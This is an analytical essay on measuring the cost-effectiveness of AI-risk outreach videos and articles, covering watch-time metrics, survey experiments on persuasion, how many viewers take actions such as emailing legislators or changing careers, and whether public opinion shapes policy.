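Newspapers may be competitive too. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that has worked mostly with traditional media, estimated that its articles got 254 minutes of reading per dollar, assuming that readers spend about one minute on a short article and two on a long one. He admits that his figures may be too high. He mostly inferred readership from circulation, and many people who buy a newspaper never read a given article.

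The table has a more serious flaw as a guide to the next grant, because the two videos are in it partly because they did well. 80,000 Hours had expected the AI 2027 video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. At 50,000 views and the same average watch time, it would have bought about 3 viewer-minutes per dollar, fewer than YouTube advertising, whose price is known beforehand. A funder deciding in advance has to average over successes and failures, and studies of existing channels tend to miss the failures, since channels that never found an audience have often shut down.

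80,000 Hours also announced the AI 2027 video in a newsletter with about 500,000 subscribers, which a new creator wouldn't have. The $160,000 excludes the cost of building that list. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships between 2023 and mid-2025, while the list roughly doubled. The newsletter probably supplied only a small part of the video's 8.9 million views. Its readers may have mattered more in the first days, when YouTube was working out whom to show the video to, but the click-through rate rose as the video reached viewers beyond them.

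Cost per view also depends on when the views are counted. The AI 2027 video had 5.1 million views when 80,000 Hours published its 2025 review and 8.9 million by December, so its cost per view fell from 3.1 cents to 1.8 cents without any new spending. The Grok video later passed three million views, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*. Comparing a month-old video with one that has been online for three years therefore favours the older one. The host of Doom Debates, a channel near the bottom of the QAVM ranking, complained that a young channel has to spend money before it has an audience, so a ranking based on past results will miss good early investments. Abramovitch refused to credit expected growth because every creator would predict plenty of it. He is probably right to keep forecasts out of the measurement, but the funder can still compare channels at the same age.

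### How errors change the ranking

Creators disputed many of the study's inputs, and some of the corrections were larger than the differences between channels. In a comment on Abramovitch and Austin's article, Trazzi wrote that his TikTok clips had earned 389 QAVM per dollar, not the 18 in the spreadsheet. He said the spreadsheet understated his watch time by a factor of about ten and listed his costs as $24,000, when he had worked only four weeks on his grant, at $2,000 a week.

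Abramovitch stood by the cost. He replied that Trazzi had been posting clips for 13 weeks, which came to $26,000 at the weekly rate Trazzi had asked for, whether or not he had been paid. The study's own rule supports Abramovitch on this. Trazzi then supplied a total of 4.15 million minutes, which makes 160 per dollar even at $26,000, almost nine times the original figure of 18. In the same exchange, Trazzi described the 18 as plain viewer-minutes per dollar, so his figure of 389 probably had no quality adjustment either, despite its label.

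Quality scores change the result by another factor of ten. Abramovitch scored the clips 0.1 overall, arguing that excerpts from other people's podcasts don't get a message across well. At that score, 160 viewer-minutes are worth 16 QAVM. Trazzi proposed 1.0, because most of the watch time came from clips several minutes long and 88% of his viewers were over 25. That would give the clips 160 QAVM per dollar and place them among the good channels. Trazzi has an obvious interest in a high score, but he halved his fidelity score after another commenter called it implausible and he saw how strictly Abramovitch had scored everyone else.

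Viewer-minutes per dollar depend heavily on what counts as a channel's work, as Robert Miles's figures show. The study estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for $1 million (ten years at $100,000 a year), or 32 minutes per dollar. Miles replied that his channel's actual watch time was 46.4 million minutes and that his grants came to only about $300,000, a total he got from an AI research tool. That would be 155 minutes per dollar. Including his appearances on Computerphile, a computer science channel, adds an estimated 97 million minutes and raises the figure to 479. The study's estimate was clearly too low, but 479 is too high, because Computerphile has its own costs and supplied the audience, and because the $300,000 leaves out the years when Miles paid for the work himself.

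The estimates for podcasts probably err in the other direction. Viewers of Trazzi's most viewed podcast episodes watch an average of 12% of each episode, so assuming 33% would overstate watch time almost threefold. He also noted that the 17 million views the study listed for the Future of Life Institute's podcast belonged to the institute's whole YouTube channel. About 12 million came from three films on autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and he counted only about 1 million for the podcast. Abramovitch had meant to measure the whole channel and accepted that the estimate was very uncertain, but if the $500,000 cost covers only the podcast, the ratio divides the whole channel's audience by the podcast's cost.

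Paid promotion can inflate results in a way that is easy to miss. Abramovitch argued that buying views doesn't distort the calculation because the cost includes the advertising bill. That is true if the creator supplies measured watch time, but not if the evaluator uses the default assumption that viewers watch 33% of a video. Suppose a creator promotes a one-hour podcast at 3 cents a view. Under the default, each view counts as 20 minutes, which gives about 660 viewer-minutes per dollar. If people actually leave after 15 seconds, the true figure is about 8, which is ordinary for advertising.

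Trazzi suggests comparing likes with views. A video with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a ratio of 0.25%, which he estimates is 20 to 40 times too low for a video that people found without advertising. An earlier explainer on AI by 80,000 Hours had 1.1 million views and 500 likes, a ratio of about 0.05%, and the organisation confirmed that it had advertised the video heavily. The AI 2027 video has a ratio of about 4%. People may still watch a video with a low ratio. 80,000 Hours reported that viewers of the explainer watched 58.7% of it on average, and believed this included people who came through YouTube advertisements. Viewers on other advertising platforms watched much less.

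Even when all the data are right, the ranking of channels depends on the unit. The study counted minutes and concluded that short clips were among the less cost-effective formats, but counting minutes almost automatically favours longer videos. When one commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's TikTok came first with 217, followed by AI in Context with 36 and Rational Animations with 5. If each further minute adds less than the one before, the best ranking lies somewhere between these two.

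The funder can avoid most of these problems by asking applicants for a few documents before she ranks them. A screenshot of total watch time from the channel's own statistics replaces the 33% assumption, and a breakdown by traffic source shows how much of that time came from advertising. She also needs a budget that includes unpaid hours and covers the same videos as the watch time. People may still dispute the quality scores, so she should set them before she sees the ranking.

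### An hour of watching and an hour of reading

80,000 Hours faces a harder comparison within its own organisation, between its videos and the long articles about careers and global problems that its website has offered for years. Viewers of a YouTube video are less likely than website readers to be the people it wants to reach, and they probably pay less attention. But most of them would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. The head of the video programme thinks an hour of watching could reasonably be valued at anywhere from 1/3 to 1/300 of an hour of reading.

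To convert, divide the cost of a video hour by its relative value:

| Value of a video hour | AI 2027 video, per reading-equivalent hour | Grok video, per reading-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 of a reading hour | $0.34 | $1.25 |
| 1/300 of a reading hour | $34 | $125 |

People watched the AI 2027 video for 1.4 million hours. If an hour of watching does 1/3 as much good as an hour of reading, the video did as much good as 467,000 hours of reading, about three times what the whole website drew in 2024. If the fraction is 1/300, the video was worth fewer than 4,700 hours of reading, or about eleven days of the website's normal traffic.

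A commenter on the review that 80,000 Hours (2025) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum calculated what the organisation as a whole spends per hour of engagement. It was $14.90 in 2022 and $18 in 2024, when 80,000 Hours spent $10.38 million and counted 578,733 hours. If an hour of watching is worth 1/3 of an hour of reading, both videos cost much less than $18 for the equivalent of an hour of reading. If it is worth 1/300, the AI 2027 video costs about twice that benchmark and the Grok video about seven times. The AI 2027 video breaks even at 1/157 and the Grok video at 1/43.

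The $18 figure is only a rough benchmark, however. 80,000 Hours' spending includes career advice, the job board and a headhunting service, but its count of hours excludes time spent on advice calls and the job board, along with most engagement from paid marketing. An hour of its content therefore costs less than $18, perhaps much less. If content accounted for half of the budget, the figure would be $9, and the videos would have to be worth twice as much per hour to match it. Also, almost two thirds of the hours were spent on podcasts, and listening to them may be closer to watching videos than to reading.

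80,000 Hours is more optimistic, saying that even at 1/300, the videos' cost per adjusted hour is towards the lower end of what it accepts for other programmes. That could well be true if the comparison is with something like individual career advice, which costs a lot per hour and may change a person's plans directly. But it doesn't show that the videos are better value than the website.

In an earlier comparison, 80,000 Hours found that when it advertised its ten-minute explainers, an extra hour of watching cost about a hundredth as much as an extra hour of reading. Including production raised that to about a tenth, because the videos had to be made while the articles already existed. On those figures, a new video is the better buy only if an hour of watching is worth more than a tenth of an hour of reading. Reading time also depends partly on advertising. 80,000 Hours once said that changes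 in its marketing budget were the best predictor of changes in the time people spent on its website.

A low cost per hour of attention was also a poor guide to who was watching. In 2025, 80,000 Hours analysed its paid marketing and concluded that advertisements and sponsorships weren't attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It cut its yearly marketing budget from about $3 million to $1 million and moved towards content that people find for themselves, especially video.

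The funder's own 20-minute video, with 500,000 views, would provide 55,000 watch hours at $1.82 each. To match the $18 benchmark, an hour of watching it would have to be worth about a tenth as much as an hour of reading the website. That is well inside the range from 1/3 to 1/300, but an hour of the AI 2027 video could be worth one-sixteenth as much as an hour of the funder's video and still break even.

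## Estimating how far content changes beliefs

People would watch the funder's 20-minute video for about 55,000 hours in total, but watch time doesn't show whether they learned anything. YouTube would record the same minutes for a viewer who finishes with a new worry, one who clicked because he already had that worry, and one who watches to the end because he enjoys disagreeing. Likes and comments don't help much, since few viewers leave them. To find out whether the video changes beliefs, the funder has to compare people who saw it with similar people who didn't.

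### How a survey experiment works

She can recruit participants through an online panel, a service that pays people to answer surveys, and have a computer randomly assign each person to one of two groups. The treatment group watches the video, while the control group watches something equally long on an unrelated subject. Both groups then answer the same questions, and the difference between their average answers is the estimated effect of the video. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar in age, politics and prior opinions, apart from chance differences that shrink as the sample grows.

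The questions should measure learning and persuasion separately, because a viewer can learn a fact without changing their beliefs or priorities. Asking what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026 tests learning. Asking how likely people are to lose control of AI tests whether viewers believe the argument, and asking them to name the country's most important issues tests whether they care.

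The answers collected straight after the video measure only its immediate effect. To measure how much of that effect lasts, the funder asks both groups the same questions some weeks later, without showing the video again. Some participants won't reply, and if those who disliked the video are more likely to drop out, it will look more persuasive than it was. She still needs the control group for the follow-up, because opinion may have moved for other reasons. For example, in the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, about 7% of participants in December 2022 named AI as a possible cause of human extinction before seeing any material. In a new sample in April 2023, after months of news about ChatGPT, about 12% did. The first sample included Dutch people and the second was entirely American, so the news may not explain the whole rise.

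Surveying the same people before and after a video, without a control group, is cheaper but much less reliable. Someone who gives an unusually low answer the first time, perhaps because he misread the scale, will tend to give a more typical one the second time, whatever he watched in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested whether conversations with AI weaken belief in conspiracy theories, had a control group discuss something irrelevant, such as cats versus dogs, to rule this out. It also varied when participants rated their belief, because having to explain a belief can expose gaps in it and change the rating before any persuasion begins.

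### Experiments with a control group

The best evidence on AI risk messages comes from three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran in 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Most of the 10,800 participants were American, and the rest were British. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses, so they couldn't later pick whichever result looked best. Each treatment group read five headlines and their opening lines on one topic, either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't distort the comparison.

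The existential-risk headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. That is 6–7% of the scale's range, a respectable effect for five headlines. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range. This result was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they had tested. Someone can also believe that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe without thinking that it will. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that their original question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be.

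They tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from harms such as bias and misinformation, and found no consistent sign of it. Even after reading about extinction, participants worried more about immediate harms. A funder therefore has little reason to fear that her video will make individual viewers care less about other problems with AI. Such warnings could still draw money or regulators' attention away from those problems, a question that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats as open.

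The tone of a message may also matter. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna tested three articles on 1,200 Americans. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of them. The frightening article raised the share who rated existential risk from AI "extremely high" from 2% to 9%. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one scored highest, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Johanna's explanation is that its readers were more convinced that regulation would work. That is plausible, and it matters for an audience that already wants rules but doubts that anyone will write good ones. However, she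 tested only one article per tone, so other differences between the articles could explain the results, and she warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

AI Impacts, a research group, found much smaller changes. In its study *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one short argument and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same.

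One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. If people find an irrelevant argument about as convincing as the real ones, a funder shouldn't rely on asking viewers whether a video was convincing.

In an earlier round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument, and the effect reversed, with 21 people lowering their estimates, 7 raising them and 12 leaving them unchanged. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests a problem with testing a video in isolation, because YouTube viewers can read objections in the comments and may see a rebuttal next.

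### Bigger numbers from weaker designs

Studies without a control group tend to report larger effects. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, 500 Americans and Dutch people read an article or watched a video, and their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. That is about five times the rise AI Impacts found. Participants could easily guess which way their second answer was supposed to go. But the lack of a control group probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because the material was also different and the survey took place in December 2022, when fewer people had heard the argument.

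In its second study, in April 2023, the organisation tested seven items on 50 Americans each and found rises of between about 4 and 11 points. It concluded that trusted outlets may be more persuasive. However, *Time* published both the article with the largest rise, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and one of the two with the smallest, so an article's argument or author may matter at least as much as its outlet.

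A more recent study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), also had no control group. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event where Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote, and took questions, for about an hour in all. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Soares was also helping to evaluate his own talk, and another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If some of those 40 left because they were unconvinced, the true rise was smaller.

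Noah Wilson's pilot study is weaker still, though its results look the most impressive. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, had 100 people read one of four texts about AI risk and then asked whether it had changed their concern. The whole survey took them an average of three minutes, and 79% said they were more concerned. Wilson concluded that public opinion on AI risk is "highly tractable". He may be right, but his study can't show it, for several reasons:

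- Everyone read a text about AI risk, so there was no untreated group to compare them with.
- Participants judged their own change of mind, straight after reading something plainly meant to change it.
- Of the five possible answers, three were degrees of "more concerned" and only one was "less concerned". People clicking at random would have reported more concern 60% of the time.
- Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family.

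Wilson also reported a "medium" effect size for concern, which he took to mean that the reading had a moderate impact. But the statistic he used, Cohen's *f*, measures how much the four texts differed from one another. It would be zero if all four had raised concern by the same amount, however large. The differences between the texts also weren't statistically significant. Wilson intended the study as a pilot and paid only $125.71 for the 80 participants he didn't know. For the same money, he could have given half of them a text about something else and asked everyone to rate their concern from 0 to 10, although with so few people he would only have detected a very large effect.

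Ranking messages against each other doesn't measure persuasion either. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the Seismic Foundation and its partners showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Each person did 15 rounds, which is enough to rank the messages reliably but doesn't show how far any of them changes people's beliefs. Extinction ranked last, which is compatible with the rise that Hoes and Gilardi measured. Such a ranking can help a funder choose between two scripts, but deciding whether to pay for any video at all requires a study with a control group.

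None of these studies reports what participants believed weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but it didn't check whether its own did.

### Why most persuasion is small

Researchers have studied persuasion far more thoroughly in election campaigns. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. On average, an ad changed a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. Effects were similarly small for Democrats and Republicans, for attack ads and positive ones, and early and late in the campaign. Funders should therefore be sceptical of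 creators who promise that their videos will work far better because they have found the right message or audience.

Effects can be even smaller outside surveys. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on methods such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. By the time of a general election, most voters know which party they prefer and have heard from both sides. Contact long before election day did persuade people, but the effects faded before the vote.

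Results from different studies are hard to compare when some messages reach everyone and others reach only a few people, or when most of the audience already agrees. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion: Empirical Evidence*, use a persuasion rate to put them on one scale:

persuasion rate = (*y*ₜ − *y*ₖ) ÷ (*e*ₜ − *e*ₖ) × 1 ÷ (1 − *y*₀)

Here *y*ₜ and *y*ₖ are the shares of the treatment and control groups that hold the view, *e*ₜ and *e*ₖ are the shares that received the message, and *y*₀ is the share that would hold the view without it. The result is the share the message persuaded among people who wouldn't otherwise hold the view. Johanna's experiment gave the frightening article to everyone in the treatment group and no one in the control group, so the article's persuasion rate for "extremely high" risk was 0.07 ÷ 0.98, or about 7%. A rise of 7 points in support for AI regulation,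 which 75% of Americans already want, would mean a persuasion rate of 28%. A video with a good argument for regulation can therefore produce only a small shift, because few viewers are left to persuade.

It may be easier to change people's views on AI risk than on a presidential election. The shifts that Hoes and Gilardi measured on a five-point scale were about five times those of the campaign ads, though they measured ratings of a technology's capability rather than how much people liked a candidate. People tend to move further when they know little about a subject or have no party line to follow. At the Harvard event, estimates rose by 12 points among those who had heard a little about AI risk, by 10 among those with moderate exposure and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The groups were small and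 the study was uncontrolled, but the results fit the tendency for people who know less to move further.

This weakens the case for funding another general introduction, because the audience new to the argument has been shrinking since 2022. Particular facts can still be unfamiliar. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which the July script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies. For August, the researchers replaced those warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. They report that this had a sizeable persuasive effect and that participants stopped dismissing future dangers as implausible. Most participants had not heard of the incident, although it had been in the news for weeks. The finding is a good reason to test such a script, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate from it because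 Engagious gives no figures and had no control group.

### The cost of a change that lasts

The effect of content on beliefs can fade as people forget what they watched, hear the other side and go back to the opinions of those around them. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw, 2011) found that ads in a Texas governor's race had strong effects that soon disappeared. The effects of written arguments may last longer. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that opinion articles moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the effect was still measurable after a month. Nobody knows yet whether the effect of a 20-minute video about AI fades as quickly as a campaign ad's or lasts more like an opinion article's.

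The measured effect can also shrink because the control group learns the same information elsewhere. Suppose a video explains an incident that every newspaper covers a month later. Its viewers may remember everything, but the funder has only paid for them to learn it a month earlier than other people.

To turn a measured shift into a price, she divides the cost by the number of people whose view changed and stayed changed:

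cost per lasting change = cost ÷ (unique reach × immediate shift × share remaining)

Suppose the funder's $100,000 video gets its 500,000 views from 400,000 different people. In a survey experiment, 40% of the control group and 44% of the treatment group say they are concerned about losing control of AI, a difference of 4 percentage points. If viewers respond like the participants, the video increases the number of people who say they are concerned by 16,000, at a cost of $6.25 per additional person. If the effect halves every *h* weeks, the share remaining after *t* weeks is (1/2)^(*t*/*h*).

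Now suppose she counts only changes that remain after 12 weeks. If the effect halves every 12 weeks, 8,000 people are left, at $12.50 each. If it halves every two weeks, only 1/64 of it remains, which leaves 250 people at $400 each. Both half-lives are assumptions, and the cost per person is 32 times higher under the shorter one. A follow-up at four weeks would help a lot, because about 3.2 of the 4 points would remain at the slow rate and only 1 at the fast rate.

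Real effects may not shrink so regularly. They could fall sharply in the first few days and then level off. If they did, a two-week half-life measured early on would greatly underestimate the effect remaining in the twelfth week. Two follow-ups are therefore better than one.

The calculation also requires the change in the share of people who hold a view. A 4-point rise in the average estimate of extinction risk can't be used instead, because it could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a great deal. The change in share is itself a net figure. If 10% of viewers become concerned and 6% stop being concerned, the experiment will show a 4-point rise in the share who are concerned.

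### Viewers who already agree

Participants in a survey experiment watch what the researcher gives them, usually to the end, because they want to be paid. On YouTube, people choose what to watch and leave when they like. If viewers watch a third of the funder's video on average, many will never reach an argument in the 15th minute. The funder can partly correct for this difference by letting participants stop the video whenever they want.

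Correcting for who chooses to click is harder. The Harvard audience shows how unrepresentative volunteers can be. Before the talk, their median estimate of the risk was about 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The event also had little room to raise the share of the audience who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which was 93% beforehand and 96% afterward.

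The funder can use the persuasion rate to roughly adjust her estimate. In her experiment, 60% of people would not have been concerned without the video, and it persuaded 4 ÷ 60, or 6.7%, of them. Suppose that 80% of the people who click on the video are already concerned. If it persuades 6.7% of the remaining 20%, concern among real viewers rises by only 1.3 points, and every price triples.

| Audience | Cost per change, immediately | After 12 weeks, halving every 12 weeks | After 12 weeks, halving every 2 weeks |
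|---|---|---|---|
| Like the survey participants (40% already concerned) | $6.25 | $12.50 | $400 |
| Mostly in agreement (80% already concerned) | $18.75 | $37.50 | $1,200 |

The adjustment assumes that unconcerned people who choose the video are as persuadable as those who were paid to watch it. They may be more persuadable because the title interested them, or less so because they clicked to argue. To find out, the funder can first show participants several titles and thumbnails, ask which video they would pick, and then assign the videos at random regardless of their answers. The effect among those who would have picked the video being tested is a better guide to its effect on YouTube than the average for the whole sample.

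Self-selection is likely to be weaker when a general channel covers AI risk once. People who watch SciShow every week mostly come for the science, so an episode on AI reaches many who would never have searched for the subject. A specialist channel's subscribers are already interested in AI risk, although a popular video can spread well beyond them. For the same number of views, a sponsored episode on a general channel may change more minds even if the specialist makes the better video.

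A video may be worth funding even if its viewers already agree with it, because it might make AI a higher priority for them. In Jain's poll, most of the voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction didn't name it as a top issue. An experiment that measures only whether people are concerned would miss a change in how they rank AI against other issues.

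## Estimating how many viewers act and what their actions achieve

A viewer's worry about AI can reduce the risk only if it changes what she does. Her poll answers or her vote may change, and politicians notice both, but most theories of change depend on some viewers doing more, such as writing to a legislator, donating or changing career. The funder with $100,000 therefore has to estimate how many people her video would move to act and what their actions would achieve.

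For each kind of action *i*, the number of extra people who take it is:

extra people = *N* × (*cᵢ* − *hᵢ*)

*N* is the video's unique reach, *cᵢ* is the conversion rate (the share of viewers who take the action) and *hᵢ* is the share who would have taken it anyway. She then multiplies each result by the value she places on that action and adds them up. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi proposed simply multiplying views and the quality scores from the QAVM formula by the number of successful calls to action per view. But his version gives a score of zero to any video without a call to action, and it counts an email and a career change equally. Trazzi himself suspected that it was short-sighted.

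### Tracing what viewers do

| Method | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A link that appears in only one video | Clicks, and actions that follow them | Viewers who search for the organisation later, and people they tell about it |
| Sign-up counts | Everyone who joins a mailing list or course | Which of them came because of the video |
| Surveys of people in the field | The influences they remember | Influences they forgot, and everyone who watched but never joined |
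| Traffic before and after release | A sudden jump | Whether news or advertising caused it, and actions that come months later |

None of these methods measures *hᵢ*. Tracking a link can even overstate a video's effect, because a viewer who had already decided to write to her senator may happen to use that link.

Before-and-after comparisons of a release also depend on how long after it the analyst measures. When 80,000 Hours published a new edition of its career guide in 2023, newsletter sign-ups in the first month were 212% higher than in the month before. Over the first six months, weekly time on the website rose by only about 30%. These are different measures, but a funder who saw only the sign-up figure would probably expect too much. 80,000 Hours was also advertising heavily that year, so the guide may not have caused all of either increase.

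Trazzi suggested checking traffic after particular videos. Robert Miles had made one about careers in AI safety that linked to 80,000 Hours' advising service. The service received 9,444 applications in 2024, or about 180 a week. An extra 50 applications in the week after the video's release would stand out from the usual variation, but an extra five would not. Asking applicants on the form how they found the service would be a better way to measure small effects.

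### The Siliconversations emails

The Siliconversations video led to at least 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views, but one person can send several emails. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) counts more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers from more than 30,000 people, or about five each. An American can write to two senators and a representative in one sitting, and some people return for later campaigns.

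If each person who responded to Siliconversations sent three emails, about 670 people acted, or 0.8% of views. If each sent five, 400 people acted, or 0.5%. The conversion rate could be somewhat higher, since some people watch a video twice and there were at most 80,000 views. But a funder who multiplies her own unique reach by 2.5% to estimate how many people will act will probably get a number several times too high.

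Even 0.5% looks good for an audience made up mostly of strangers. VoterVoice, a company that sells software for contacting legislators, reports an action rate of 6.9% for its clients' advocacy emails, but those emails go mostly to existing supporters, so a higher rate is expected. Emailing supporters more often may not help much. According to FiscalNote's *Beyond the Send* (2026), VoterVoice's clients sent 15% more emails in the latest year but did not get more attention as a result.

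The video that ControlAI made with Rational Animations had about 17.5 times as many views. Nobody has published how many emails it led to, but Trazzi believes the number was much smaller. If it was below 2,000, fewer than 0.14% of views led to an email. At a rate of 2.5%, the video would have led to 35,000 emails, more than a fifth of all the messages in Miotti's report.

Trazzi credits Siliconversations' exclusive focus on the email, and Siliconversations also told viewers that sending it took only 17 seconds. Both probably helped, but where viewers lived and when they heard the request could also explain much of the gap. Suppose that 80% of Siliconversations' viewers lived in countries where ControlAI's tool worked, but only 50% of Rational Animations' viewers did. This would make Rational Animations' rate 1.6 times lower. If Rational Animations made its request near the end, when only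 a third of viewers were still watching, its rate would fall by another factor of three. Together these would explain a factor of about five, while the total gap is a factor of at least 17.5. The percentages are invented, but ControlAI could replace them with real ones from the two channels' statistics.

The remaining difference could come from the request or from how loyal the viewers were. A small channel's first 80,000 views come largely from people who already follow it, while a video with 1.4 million views has reached many people who had never heard of the channel. The format may also matter, since someone absorbed in an animated story may not want to stop to fill in a form.

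A funder can separate the effect of the request from that of the audience by making two versions of a video, one about the email and one that mentions it at the end, and randomly assigning members of an online panel to watch one of them. She then gives everyone the same optional link to the email tool and counts completed emails instead of asking people whether they would send one. To estimate *hᵢ*, she can give the same link to a holdout group that watches something unrelated. The rates will differ from those on YouTube, but the comparison between versions should still be useful.

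ControlAI could also answer much of this question with its existing data. Miotti's report lists 14 videos with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers in total. For each video, ControlAI could publish the views, the clicks on its link, how many people sent a message and how many of them had never used the tool before. Without those figures, a funder can't tell whether Siliconversations' result was typical of a direct request or the best of 14 attempts.

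### Careers

Very few viewers change career because of a video, but one good researcher could matter more than thousands of emails. Suppose the funder's video reaches 400,000 people and 0.5% of them email a legislator. If a fifth of those would have done so anyway, the video adds 1,600 people sending emails. If one viewer in 100,000 moves into AI safety and half of those would have done so anyway, the video also adds two career changes. If the funder thinks a career change is worth 1,000 people sending emails, the two career changes are worth 2,000, which is more than the 1,600 the video added.

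She could never confirm such a small number by surveying viewers. Even if the expected number of career changes among viewers is four, including those that would have happened anyway, chance alone could make the actual number anywhere from one to eight. It makes more sense to ask people who have entered the field what brought them there.

Abramovitch and Austin estimate that Miles's channel cost $1 million. If it led only to the three careers that Abramovitch heard about, each cost about $333,000, compared with about $33,000 if it led to 30. Thirty is quite possible, but nobody has counted. Some of these people might have entered the field a year or two later without Miles, in which case the channel added only those extra years of work.

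Larger surveys show how often people name an organisation. In the 2024 EA Survey of the effective altruism community, 59% of respondents mentioned 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved, more than mentioned any other factor. When asked what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact, 34% mentioned it, fewer than mentioned personal connections. These figures cover the organisation's website, podcast, advice and job board together, and the survey came before its new video channel, so they provide very little evidence about videos. They also describe involvement in effective altruism, which is a wider community than AI safety.

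Surveys that ask people in AI safety what led them there leave out everyone who watched or read something and lost interest, so they can't show what fraction of the audience entered the field. Respondents can also name several influences, so several organisations may claim the same person. If someone found Robert Miles on YouTube, then took a course and then got advice from 80,000 Hours, three funders could each report one career change. A cautious funder would estimate how likely that person was to enter the field without the video, and credit the video only with how much it raised that likelihood.

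80,000 Hours uses a stricter test for its headhunting service. It describes 15 cases where an employer hired someone who hadn't applied by another route and whom it wasn't otherwise considering. A video can rarely meet that standard. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, could come closer to it by asking applicants which videos they had watched before applying and whether they had already planned to take a course. Asking then would also reduce the memory problem, because an applicant is more likely to remember a video from last month than one from eight years ago.

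### Whether public opinion moves policy

Political scientists disagree about how much politicians respond to the public. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with the preferences of middle-income Americans, Americans near the top of the income distribution, and organised interest groups. Middle-income Americans' preferences predicted policy fairly well on their own, but their effect was close to zero once Gilens and Page accounted for the other two groups' preferences.

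Burstein had reached a more optimistic conclusion in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), a review of earlier studies. He found that public opinion affected policy in about three quarters of the relationships researchers had tested, and that the effect was stronger when the public considered an issue important. He cautioned that researchers tend to study issues the public cares about, so this figure may overstate how responsive governments are.

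The dispute arises partly because it is hard to separate the influence of groups that usually want the same thing. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, reanalyzed Gilens's data and found that majorities of middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more than half the time. So middle-income Americans often get what they want, though perhaps because richer people want it too.

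For AI, the interest groups may be the bigger obstacle. lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counted at least 530 meetings on AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and ControlAI concentrated on ordinary members of parliament, so the figures don't prove undue influence, but they do show the access a public campaign has to compete with. Burstein's finding about importance suggests that a campaign would compete better if more of the people who already want regulation treated it as a priority.

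### Messages to legislators

Messages from constituents give a politician more information than a poll does, because they show that particular voters care enough to write. *Talking to Congress*, a forum post on constituent contact, cites two studies of state legislators. In Michigan, researchers randomly chose which legislators constituents would contact, and contact raised the probability of supporting a bill by 12%. In New Hampshire, contact increased support for key requests by 20%. These are large effects, but the bills, on school bullying and smoking at work, required much less of legislators than a ban on superintelligence would. State legislators also have less mail to read than members of Congress.

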